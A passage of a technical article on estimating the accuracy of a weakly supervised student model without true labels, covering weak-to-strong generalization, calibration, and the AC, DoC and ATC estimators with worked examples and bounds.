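# Estimating a weakly supervised student's accuracy from its own confidence

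## The problem: a student to be measured and no true labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model, trained only on a less capable model's answers, becomes more accurate than the model that taught it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted a way to study a problem they expected in the future, when people will have to train models whose work they cannot reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Nobody had such models to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The large model is called the student, the small one is the weak supervisor, and the supervisor's answers, on which the student is trained, are weak labels.

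Anyone who trains a student on weak labels in practice will want to know how accurate it is, but will have no true labels to check it against. One easily obtained source of evidence is the student's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the answer it picks. Researchers have published several ways to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence, but they designed them for models trained on true labels rather than weak ones.

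### The experiment

Burns and colleagues took 22 public language datasets, on subjects including ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, and turned each into a set of two-way questions. For example, they turned a multiple-choice question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer to be judged correct or incorrect. They balanced the two classes so that guessing scores 50%. They split each dataset in half, keeping items that shared a question or a passage in the same half.

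They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on the first half with its true labels. The supervisor then labelled the second half. It had never seen those items, so it could not repeat their true labels from memory. Its labels were soft, which means it gave each item a probability for every class rather than a hard label that names only one. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the second half with these weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do on the task with good supervision.

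The headline measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 when the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports that on SciQ, a set of science questions, the supervisor (GPT-2) scored 64.7%, the student (Qwen-14B) 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 points out of a possible 28.7, a PGR of 0.46. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the same pair of models had a PGR below 0.04.

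The original results were about as uneven. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors gave a PGR near zero. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, they usually recovered about a tenth of the gap. So a developer cannot assume that a new student will match a typical figure from the literature.

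The setting comes from these experiments, and methods have advanced a good deal since. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat-preference task where two of the researchers, working by hand, had reached 0.23. The agents got their scores from a server that held the true labels. At production scale, one of their best methods gave no gain beyond noise. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network on a separate, labelled dataset, then discarded the weak labels that the network rated as unreliable. This came close to the results of training on true labels.

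### What an accuracy estimate would be for

Both of those studies relied partly on true labels, as did the 2023 study. Every term in the PGR formula is an accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires true labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against the truth many times while improving their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. A developer whose task nobody can grade can't make these checks, but still has to choose between students trained with different settings. The developer then has to decide how far to rely on the chosen student, which depends on whether it is right 65% or 90% of the time.

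The choice with the best numerical evidence is when to stop training. A student trained on weak labels for long enough will also fit the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. In practice, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw its true accuracy rise and then fall well before it had finished one pass through the data. Shi, Cheng and colleagues also report in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong students overfit to their supervisors' wrong labels.

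On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared the student at three points in each training run: the end of training, the point where it best matched the weak labels on held-out items, which anyone can find without true labels, and the point where its true accuracy was highest. They call stopping at the third point cheating because finding it requires the true labels. Stopping there gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end and about 0.10 higher than stopping by the weak labels.

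Those 10 points are roughly what a perfect accuracy estimate could add to the best rule they tried that uses no true labels. The figure is probably a little too high because, as Burns and colleagues note, the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value. On SciQ, where the gap is 28.7 points, 10 points of PGR come to just under 3 points of accuracy, which is still worth having, particularly as it requires no further training.

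In a fair version of the experiment, no decision about the student uses true labels. The research group EleutherAI did this in its replication by splitting the data four ways: true labels to train the supervisor, weak labels to train the student, more weak labels to decide when to stop training, and true labels for the final test. In real use, there are no true labels for the final test either. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's error without any labels.

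### Accuracy, agreement and copied errors

Four quantities recur in what follows. The student's accuracy, A, is the share of items on which its prediction is true. Supervisor accuracy, W, is the share on which the weak label is true. Agreement, G, is the share on which student and weak label coincide (for a soft label, one takes the more probable class). The error-copying rate, a0, is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats. Here are ten invented items:

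| Item | Student's confidence | Student's prediction | Weak label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | no | no | no |
| 3 | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1.0 | no | no | no |
| 5 | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.8 | no | no | no |
| 7 | 0.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | 0.8 | no | no | yes |
| 9 | 0.8 | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | 0.8 | no | yes | no |

The supervisor is wrong on items 5, 8, 9 and 10, so W is 0.6. The student repeats the first three of those mistakes and corrects the fourth, so a0 is 0.75 and A is 0.7. It matches the weak label on every item except 10, so G is 0.9.

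Agreement well above supervisor accuracy, as in this table, is proof of copying. The student and supervisor can both be right on at most a share W of the items, so at least G − W of all items must be shared mistakes. Here that is 0.3, or three items. Burns and colleagues often found such high agreement after plain training on weak labels. They also found, contrary to their expectations, that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did.

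Without true labels, a developer doesn't have the last column of the table and so can't compute W, A or a0. (In the laboratory, the experimenter has the answers and can measure W.) The developer can still compute agreement and anything else that depends only on the student's probabilities and the weak labels, but these don't determine accuracy. If the supervisor had been right about items 5, 8 and 9, the student would be right on all ten items, and the columns the developer can see would be the same.

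### Confidence and two kinds of calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. "Correct" has one meaning in ordinary machine learning but two in the weak-to-strong setting. A student is calibrated to the truth if, among its predictions with confidence c, a share c is true, and calibrated to the weak labels if a share c matches the weak label.

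The student in the table is calibrated against the weak labels but not against the true ones. All five of its predictions at confidence 1.0 match the weak label, as do four of the five at 0.8, but only four and three of them match the true label. This case could plausibly arise in practice, because training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student that imitates its supervisor closely can inherit the supervisor's calibration error.

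The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the n items into groups of similar confidence; Guo and colleagues use intervals of equal width. For each group m, with n_m items, take the average confidence, conf_m, and the share of correct predictions, acc_m. The ECE is the average gap between the two, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

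In the table, both groups have a gap of 0.2 against the true labels, so the ECE is 0.2. The ECE against the weak labels is zero.

The ECE limits how wrong average confidence can be as a guide to accuracy. Write AC for the mean confidence over all the items. Since every item belongs to exactly one group, AC is the weighted average of the conf_m, and A is the weighted average of the acc_m with the same weights. Subtracting one from the other gives

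AC − A = Σ (n_m / n) · (conf_m − acc_m)

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, which here is the ECE, so |AC − A| ≤ ECE. For a perfectly calibrated model, the ECE is zero and average confidence equals accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) starts from this fact. The same argument with weak labels in place of true ones shows that AC differs from agreement with the weak labels by at most the ECE measured against them.

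In the table, AC is 0.9 and A is 0.7, so the difference equals the bound. This happens whenever the model is overconfident in every group or underconfident in every group. Otherwise the gaps at least partly cancel. For example, a model might make half its predictions at confidence 0.9, with 70% right, and half at 0.6, with 80% right. Its average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.75, but its ECE is 0.2. An average confidence that matches accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the individual confidences are calibrated.

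The bound is of limited use as a check because it needs the ECE on the same items whose accuracy is in question, and computing the ECE requires their true labels.

### Estimating without the answers

No formula fully solves this problem. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied models trained on labelled data and applied to unlabelled data from a different distribution. They proved that, if the model can be any classifier, the available data determine its accuracy on the new items only when they also determine how the true labels of those items depend on the inputs. Weak labels alone do not determine this relationship.

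Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, reach a similar result for weak supervision itself, in the simplified setting of squared error and a student that is linear in its labels. They construct two cases that no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish, although the student does better than a given supervisor in one and worse in the other. Any rule for telling them apart without true labels has at least an even chance of being wrong in one of the two cases. They also show that a limited number of true labels can supply the missing information.

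An estimate based on confidence therefore always assumes some relationship between confidence and truth. Average confidence (AC) estimates the student's accuracy as its mean confidence on the unlabelled items. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, finds a confidence threshold on a labelled reference set and estimates accuracy as the share of unlabelled items with confidence above that threshold. Difference of confidences (DoC), from Guillory and colleagues, starts from the accuracy on the reference set and adjusts it by the change in average confidence between that set and the unlabelled items.

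## Computing the three estimates from a trusted reference set

AC, ATC and DoC come from research on a slightly easier problem, in which the developer has a trained model, a batch of new unlabeled items, and a reference set of other items that have true labels and were kept out of training. The new items may differ from the reference items, so accuracy on the reference set may not carry over. If the reference labels come from a weak supervisor, the formulas stay the same but the results mean something else, as the next section explains.

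A_R and AC_R are the model's accuracy and average confidence on the reference set, and A_U and AC_U are the same quantities on the unlabelled items. The developer can compute all of these except A_U, which must be estimated.

### Average confidence

AC uses AC_U as the estimate of A_U and needs no reference set. The estimate is exact if the model is perfectly calibrated to the truth on the new items, because average confidence then equals accuracy, as the previous section showed.

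A developer can also use calibrated probabilities to estimate measures other than accuracy. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes a method, available in the software library NannyML, for a classifier that answers yes or no. The method estimates the number of correct "yes" answers by adding up the calibrated probabilities of "yes" over the items where the model answers "yes". It estimates the number of wrong "yes" answers by adding up one minus each of those probabilities, and similar sums cover the "no" answers. A developer can use these four counts to estimate the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is more informative than accuracy when one class is rare.

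All of this requires calibration on the new items, which calibration on the reference set does not guarantee. Models tend to be too confident on unfamiliar data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) gives this overconfidence as the reason AC overestimates a radar detector's performance when the echoes it receives differ from those it was trained on.

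### Difference of confidences

DoC measures the model's overconfidence on the reference set and corrects for it:

estimate of A_U = A_R + (AC_U − AC_R)

If the model is 5 points less confident on the new items than on the reference items, DoC puts its accuracy 5 points lower. The right-hand side can also be written AC_U − (AC_R − A_R), which is AC minus the overconfidence on the reference set. Subtracting the true accuracy gives the error of the estimate:

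estimate − A_U = (AC_U − A_U) − (AC_R − A_R)

DoC is therefore exact whenever the model is equally overconfident on both sets, even if it is badly calibrated. It can also do worse than AC, for example when the model is overconfident on both sets but more than twice as overconfident on the reference set as on the new items.

Guillory and colleagues call this formula DoC-Feat. It assumes that accuracy falls by the same amount as confidence. Their main version of DoC instead learns the relationship from several labelled datasets that differ from the reference set, such as images with added noise or blur. They compute the fall in confidence and the true fall in accuracy for each dataset, then fit a straight line to these pairs by least squares. For a new dataset, they compute the fall in confidence, use the line to predict the fall in accuracy, and subtract that prediction from A_R.

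They tested both versions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 12 network architectures. They fitted the line on artificial corruptions and estimated accuracy on six natural variants of the dataset, including sketches and video frames. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. AC reduced this to 9.2 points, DoC-Feat to 7.2 and the regression to 5.0. All the methods did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that its makers chose to defeat an ImageNet classifier, where AC missed by 47.6 points and the regression by 38.9.

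The regression needs true labels for several datasets, which a developer with a weakly supervised student is unlikely to have. From here on, DoC means the simple formula.

### Average thresholded confidence

ATC uses confidence only to sort items into two groups. The procedure is:

1. Give every item a score that is higher when the model is more certain.
2. On the reference set, find the threshold t for which the share of items scoring below t equals the share the model gets wrong, 1 − A_R.
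3. On the new items, take the share scoring t or more as the estimate of accuracy.

Garg and colleagues tried two scores, maximum confidence and negative entropy. Maximum confidence is the confidence defined above. Negative entropy is Σ p_j log p_j, where p_j is the probability of class j. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and it falls as the probability spreads out.

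With two classes, both scores depend only on the larger probability and rise with it, so they rank the items the same way and ATC gives the same estimate with either. With three classes, the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 have a higher maximum than 0.50, 0.50 and 0, but a lower negative entropy (−1.00 against −0.69).

ATC can be exact even if the threshold t separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. On the reference set, the number of items below t equals the number of wrong answers. Both counts include the wrong answers below t, so the number of right answers below t must equal the number of wrong answers above it. Garg and colleagues point out that these two kinds of misclassified item cancel. The estimate for the new items is exact if they cancel there too.

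Ties in confidence can prevent an exact fit. In the table of ten items in the previous section, the student was right on seven and its confidence was always either 1.0 or 0.8. If those items were the reference set, the share of items below the threshold should be 0.3, but it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. One then takes the closest match, which here is 0.5, so ATC would estimate accuracy on the reference set itself as 0.5 instead of 0.7.

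### A worked example

Suppose the reference set contains ten two-way items, and the model's confidences on them are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52. It gets seven right. On ten new unlabeled items, its confidences are 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.68, 0.63, 0.58, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.51.

The student's average confidence is 0.727 on the reference items, slightly above its true accuracy of 0.70, and 0.673 on the new items. AC therefore gives an estimated accuracy of 0.673 on the new items, and DoC gives 0.70 + (0.673 − 0.727) = 0.646.

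For ATC, three of the ten reference items must fall below the threshold, so the threshold must lie between 0.60 and 0.65. If it is 0.62, six of the new items are above it and the estimate is 0.60. A threshold of 0.64 fits the reference set equally well but gives an estimate of 0.50, because one new item has a confidence of 0.63. In a large reference set, neighbouring confidences are usually much closer together, so the choice of threshold matters less.

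The formulas for AC and DoC printed in the paper by Garg and colleagues mix up accuracy and error. The paper defines AC as an estimate of error but sets it equal to average confidence, which estimates accuracy. For DoC, it adds AC_U − AC_R to the error on the reference set, when it should subtract it. In the example, the printed formula gives an error of 0.30 + (0.673 − 0.727) = 0.246, or an accuracy of 0.754, so estimated accuracy rises when confidence falls. The paper reports low errors for both methods, which suggests that the mistake is only in the write-up.

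### What happens when the confidences are sharpened

A neural network classifier computes a raw score z_j, called a logit, for each class j and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 sharpens them. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so the model's predictions and accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues recommended fitting T on held-out labelled data to correct overconfidence.

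*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) fits T so that average confidence on the reference set equals accuracy there. AC_R and A_R then cancel in the DoC formula, leaving AC_U, so AC and DoC become the same estimator. Other ways of fitting T make AC_R and A_R only roughly equal, so the two estimates are close.

With two classes, temperature scaling turns a confidence p into

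p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 0.5 this is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which raises 0.60 to 0.69 and 0.90 to 0.99. Applying it to all twenty items in the example gives the following estimates:

| Estimate | Reference items, before | Reference items, after | New items, before | New items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.727 | 0.825 | 0.673 | 0.766 |
| DoC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.646 | 0.642 |
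| ATC, threshold refitted | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ATC, threshold left at 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

AC rises by more than 9 points on both sets although none of the answers change. DoC hardly changes, because its two averages rise by similar amounts. ATC doesn't change if the developer refits the threshold, but with the old threshold it gives 0.80 for a reference set on which the model's known accuracy is 0.70. A developer who compares several students, or several checkpoints of one student, therefore has to fit a new threshold for each.

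Sharpening does not change the ATC estimate once the threshold is refitted. With two classes, the sharpened confidence depends only on the original confidence and rises with it, so the items keep their order. The threshold moves from 0.62 to 0.73, and every item stays on the same side of it. Any other transformation that preserves the order of the items also leaves the refitted estimate unchanged.

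With three or more classes, the sharpened confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided, so sharpening can change the order of items by confidence. Suppose one item has probabilities 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and another has 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The first has the higher confidence, but at T = 0.5 its confidence becomes 0.52 and the second's becomes 0.57, because the first item's top two classes are almost equally probable. A threshold between the two confidences would count the first item as correct before sharpening and the second after it, so the estimate for a new batch can change even after refitting.

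Further training that rewards certainty can also reorder items, even with two classes. In one case reported in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023), ImageNet models were adapted to corrupted images by a method that makes their predictions more certain, and this raised ATC's average error from 4.0 to 10.2 points.

### How accurate the estimates are

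Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classifiers. They trained each model on one dataset and used held-out labelled items from the same source as the reference set. They then estimated the model's accuracy on data that came from a different source or had been altered, and used the true labels of that data only to score the estimates. They did this with and without temperature scaling and averaged the results over four random seeds. The table gives some of the mean absolute errors, in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

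| New data | AC | DoC | ATC, maximum confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| CivilComments | 11.03 | 10.99 | 7.14 | 7.14 |
| Entity-13, new subpopulations | 21.64 | 21.22 | 10.28 | 6.63 |
| Entity-30, new subpopulations | 26.27 | 25.42 | 14.30 | 10.57 |
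| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 14.49 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row, and AC and DoC were close together, as expected after temperature scaling. Without temperature scaling, AC's error on the natural ImageNet variants was 18.13 points and DoC's was 8.13.

CivilComments, where a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, is probably the closest of these to the binary language tasks in weak-to-strong experiments. An error of 7 points there is large for a developer's purposes, because a student with an estimated accuracy of 77% could easily be right 70% or 84% of the time.

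The last four rows come from BREEDS, a benchmark that groups ImageNet's classes into broad categories. The model trains on some members of each category and is tested on others it has never seen. All the methods did much worse here, and ATC with negative entropy was off by about 7 to 18 points. On Living-17, Garg and colleagues fitted a regression for DoC using labelled images of familiar subpopulations and applied it to unfamiliar ones. This reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, still higher than the 10.2 points for ATC, which used no regression or additional labels.

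A more recent comparison is less favourable to ATC. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same estimators in 18 settings. The average errors were 12.3 points for AC, 12.7 for DoC and about 8.5 for ATC with either score. On variants of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, AC and DoC missed by 2 points, while ATC missed by 10 with maximum confidence and 14 with negative entropy. Garg and colleagues had found the opposite on MNIST, where AC missed by 14.8 points and ATC with maximum confidence by 2.4. The two groups trained different kinds of network, which may explain the reversal. ATC is a reasonable default, but it won't necessarily be the most accurate of the three on a new task.

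### Why no formula works in every case

Garg and colleagues proved that even a developer who knows everything about the labelled reference data and the distribution of the new inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if they can also work out the true labelling rule, which is the probability of each true label given the input.

If the labelling rule is known, so is the accuracy of every classifier. To prove the converse, suppose that two different rules both fit the available information. Consider a classifier that answers "no" wherever the first rule gives "yes" a higher probability than the second does, and "yes" wherever the first rule gives it a lower probability. Its error rate is higher under the first rule than under the second, by the average absolute difference between the probabilities that the rules give to "yes". Because both rules fit, the available information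 cannot determine which error rate is correct.

Estimating accuracy therefore requires an assumption about how the new data differ from the reference data. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the labelling rule does not. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Either assumption is enough to identify accuracy in principle, but the two can lead to different estimates from the same data.

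Suppose a student answers "yes" to every message that contains a link and "no" to every other message. In the reference set, half the true labels are "yes". Links appear in 90% of the messages whose true label is "yes" and 30% of those whose true label is "no", so 60% of all messages have a link, and the student is right 80% of the time. In the new batch, 78% of messages have a link.

- Under covariate shift, a message with a link is still a "yes" with probability 0.75, and one without a link is still a "no" with probability 0.875. Accuracy is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875, or about 78%.
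- Under label shift, links are still in 90% of "yes" messages and 30% of "no" messages. The new batch must then be 80% "yes", and accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%.

The inputs and the student's outputs are identical in both cases, but its accuracy falls in one and rises in the other. If the student was calibrated on the reference set, its confidence is 0.75 with a link and 0.875 without. AC and DoC then both give 78%, which is right only under covariate shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the labelling rule stays the same. The radar study mentioned earlier states this assumption for AC and ATC.

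However, these estimators can be wrong even under pure covariate shift, where the inputs change but the labelling rule does not. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the items to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Half of these are easy items that it always gets right, and half are hard items that it gets right 60% of the time. If a new batch contains only the hard items, accuracy is 60%, but AC and DoC both still give 80%. A similar effect may partly explain the large errors on new subpopulations.

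Garg and colleagues also describe an artificial case in which ATC works perfectly. A two-class model relies on one feature that always indicates the true label and another that usually agrees with it. The model makes mistakes only on items where the second feature disagrees with the label. The new data differs only in how common these items are. A threshold fitted on the reference set then gives the right accuracy for any mix, while AC and DoC fail because the model is poorly calibrated. But if the reliable feature's range also narrows in the new data, removing its strongest signals, ATC overestimates accuracy.

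### Recent improvements

Several groups have improved on these estimators since 2025, mostly by using more information from the reference set or adding another model. One simple change is to use a separate correction for each predicted class. A model trained mainly on one class tends to be overconfident when it predicts that class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one, so a single correction for all items is wrong for both.

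Applying DoC to each answer separately can change the estimate enough to reverse its direction, as an invented example shows. Suppose that on the reference set a model answers "yes" half the time, with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7. When it answers "no", its average confidence is 0.7 and its accuracy is 0.8. Overall, its average confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.75. On a new batch it answers "yes" 80% of the time, with the same average confidence for each answer, so its overall average confidence rises to 0.86. Ordinary DoC estimates an accuracy of 0.75 + 0.06 = 0.81, while applying DoC to each answer separately gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the accuracy of each answer has stayed the same, overall accuracy has fallen, and ordinary DoC wrongly estimates a rise.

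Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues built class-wise versions of temperature scaling, DoC and ATC, fitting a separate temperature, difference or threshold for each class the model predicts. They tested these on three image classification tasks under 197 kinds of shift. The class-wise versions reduced the average error from 10.40 to 9.76 points for DoC and from 4.38 to 3.50 for ATC. The largest improvement was for ATC after temperature scaling, from 4.45 to 2.93 points.

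These tasks favoured the method because, in two of them, the researchers had deliberately made the largest training class 100 times the size of the smallest. Burns and colleagues balanced the classes in their language tasks, so the gain there may be smaller. Class-wise correction needs enough labelled reference items for each predicted class. For tasks with many classes, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues suggest letting groups of classes share a correction.

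The class-wise approach also improves estimates of other measures. In the same experiments, it reduced the average error in estimating each class's F1 score from 21.25 to 13.95 points. The remaining error is still large, which suggests that these measures are harder to estimate than accuracy.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, apply a similar idea to safety classifiers, which decide whether a chatbot's exchange with a user is safe. Rather than relying on the classifier's confidence alone, they train a small model, called a probe, for each verdict to estimate the probability that the verdict is wrong from the classifier's internal activations. If the probes are calibrated on current data, the average of these probabilities estimates the classifier's error rate. They also use the probes to reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. Final decisions were more accurate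 with separate probes for the two verdicts than with a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons. The method requires access to the classifier's internals and labelled examples to train the probes.

Li, Zhao and colleagues use a second model instead. Their method, FRAP, combines the tested model's predictions with those of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and text. It scores each item by how well the tested model's prediction agrees with the combination, then fits a threshold to these scores as ATC does. Its average error over the 18 settings was 6.53 points, compared with 8.45 for ATC with maximum confidence and 6.72 for COTT, the best of the earlier methods they tested.

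Most of FRAP's advantage over ATC seems to come from CLIP's knowledge, because replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised the error to 8.10. But CLIP was not good enough to replace the true labels, since using the tested model's rate of agreement with CLIP as the accuracy estimate gave an error of 10.32. FRAP depends on having another broadly capable model whose mistakes differ from those of the model under test. Such a model may be hard to find when the student is already the most capable model available.

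Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, compares estimating accuracy with calibrating a model on new data and estimating what share of the new items belongs to each class. He proves that, for two classes, a perfect method for any one of these problems would solve the other two. For instance, suppose someone could estimate a model's accuracy perfectly on any group of unlabelled items. The share of items that are truly "yes" equals the model's accuracy among the items it labels "yes", and one minus its accuracy among those it labels "no". Combining the two groups gives the share of "yes" in the whole batch.

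The same calculation on a group of items with equal confidence gives the share of "yes" at that confidence, which is enough to calibrate the model. Researchers can therefore use methods from one field in another, and Moreo finds that the borrowed methods are often competitive with the specialized ones. It also follows that estimating accuracy perfectly for arbitrary groups of items is at least as hard as calibrating perfectly on the new data.

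## Reading the estimates when the labels are weak

A developer with no true labels can still run all three estimators. AC needs no labels, and the supervisor can label a reference set for ATC and DoC, as long as the student did not train on those items. With hard labels, the result is an estimate of agreement, G, even though it looks like an accuracy. The difference between G and accuracy depends on how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student repeats.

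A human supervisor would usually give hard labels, which name a single class. Burns and colleagues used hard labels for chess puzzles. Soft labels behave differently, mainly in their effect on AC.

### Why the estimates turn into agreement

Training normally minimizes the cross-entropy loss. For a hard label, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to that label. Suppose the supervisor answers "yes" to a share q of the items that look alike to the student. If the student gives "yes" a probability p on all of them, its average loss is

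−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = q. With enough data and training, the student's confidence therefore becomes the probability that the supervisor would give the same answer. The average of that probability over all items is G, so AC equals G. A real student won't fit the weak labels perfectly, but AC still differs from G by at most the ECE against the weak labels, which the developer can compute.

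For DoC, agreement on the reference set, G_R, takes the place of accuracy:

estimate = G_R + (AC_U − AC_R)

If the reference items and the new items come from the same distribution, the two average confidences are equal and the estimate is G_R, apart from sampling noise. ATC gives the same estimate because a share 1 − G_R of the reference items falls below its threshold, and so does about the same share of the new items.

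Neither result depends on the student's confidence being informative. If the developer replaced every confidence with a random number between 0 and 1, both estimates would still be close to G_R. On data of this kind, ATC and DoC provide no information beyond how often the student and supervisor agree.

When the new items come from a different distribution, the estimates no longer reduce to G_R, but errors in the reference labels still affect them. DoC's estimate equals the one that true labels would have given, plus G_R − A_R. In the previous section's worked example, the model was right on seven of the ten reference items, and DoC estimated its accuracy on the new items as 0.646. If weak labels had matched nine of its answers, DoC would have given 0.846. ATC would have needed a threshold between 0.52 and 0.55, and a threshold of 0.54 would have raised its estimate from 0.60 to 0.80.

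If the supervisor is a model, it can also label the new items, so the developer can measure how often the student agrees with it directly. ATC and DoC are therefore useful only when weak labels are hard to get, such as when the supervisor is a person who has time to label one batch but not the next. Even then, they predict how often that person would agree with the student, rather than how often the student is correct.

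### The error in a two-way task

Agreement and accuracy are closely related when there are only two classes. Let a1 be the share of the supervisor's correct labels that the student also gets right. Where the supervisor is right, the student agrees with it exactly when the student is right too. Where the supervisor is wrong, the student agrees exactly when it is also wrong, which happens on a share a0 of those items. So

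A = W·a1 + (1 − W)(1 − a0)

G = W·a1 + (1 − W)·a0

Subtracting the first from the second gives

G − A = (1 − W)(2·a0 − 1)

A student's agreement with the supervisor overstates its accuracy if it repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes, and understates it if it repeats fewer than half. If the supervisor's accuracy is 0.7, agreement is 18 percentage points above accuracy for a student that repeats 80% of the mistakes, and 18 points below for one that repeats 20%. For the table of ten items in the first section, the formula gives the correct gap of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

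More data does not reduce this error. With 1,000 items and an agreement of 0.8, the standard error of the agreement is about 1.3 points, and a developer could easily mistake that for the margin of error on the student's accuracy. A better supervisor helps, because the gap between agreement and the student's accuracy is at most 1 − W, where W is the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the gap is at most 5 points, whatever the student has learned.

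The error also matters for choosing between students. Keeping more of the supervisor's correct answers raises a student's accuracy and agreement equally, but repeating fewer of its mistakes raises accuracy and lowers agreement by the same amount. Suppose two students share a supervisor with W = 0.7 and both keep 95% of its correct answers, but one repeats 90% of its mistakes and the other 30%. The first has an agreement of 0.935 and an accuracy of 0.695, while the second has an agreement of 0.755 and an accuracy of 0.875. If both students were calibrated to the weak labels, all three estimators would rank the worse one first, by 18 points.

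The same thing can happen within one training run. When a student starts to fit the supervisor's errors, its agreement with the weak labels keeps rising while its accuracy falls. This probably helps explain why, in the first section's experiments, the point where the student best matched the weak labels was not the best point to stop training.

With more than two classes, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is not necessarily right. Let c be the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student corrects. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, and

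G − A = (1 − W)(a0 − c)

With two classes, c is 1 − a0 and this becomes the earlier formula. With more classes, the student may replace some of the supervisor's mistakes with different wrong answers, so agreement can be higher than the student's accuracy even when the student repeats fewer than half of the mistakes. For example, if W is 0.7 and the student repeats 40% of the mistakes, corrects 30% and gives a different wrong answer for the other 30%, agreement is 3 points higher than accuracy.

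### The range of possible accuracies

A developer who knows W, or has a good guess at it, can say more. In a two-way task every item belongs to one of four groups, according to whether the student and the supervisor are right. Let x be the share on which both are right. The supervisor alone is right on W − x, both are wrong on G − x, and the student alone is right on whatever remains, which is 1 − W − G + x. The student's accuracy is the sum of the first share and the last:

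A = 1 − W − G + 2x

None of the four shares can be negative, so x must be at least 0 and at least W + G − 1, and at most the smaller of W and G. Substituting these limits gives

|G + W − 1| ≤ A ≤ 1 − |G − W|

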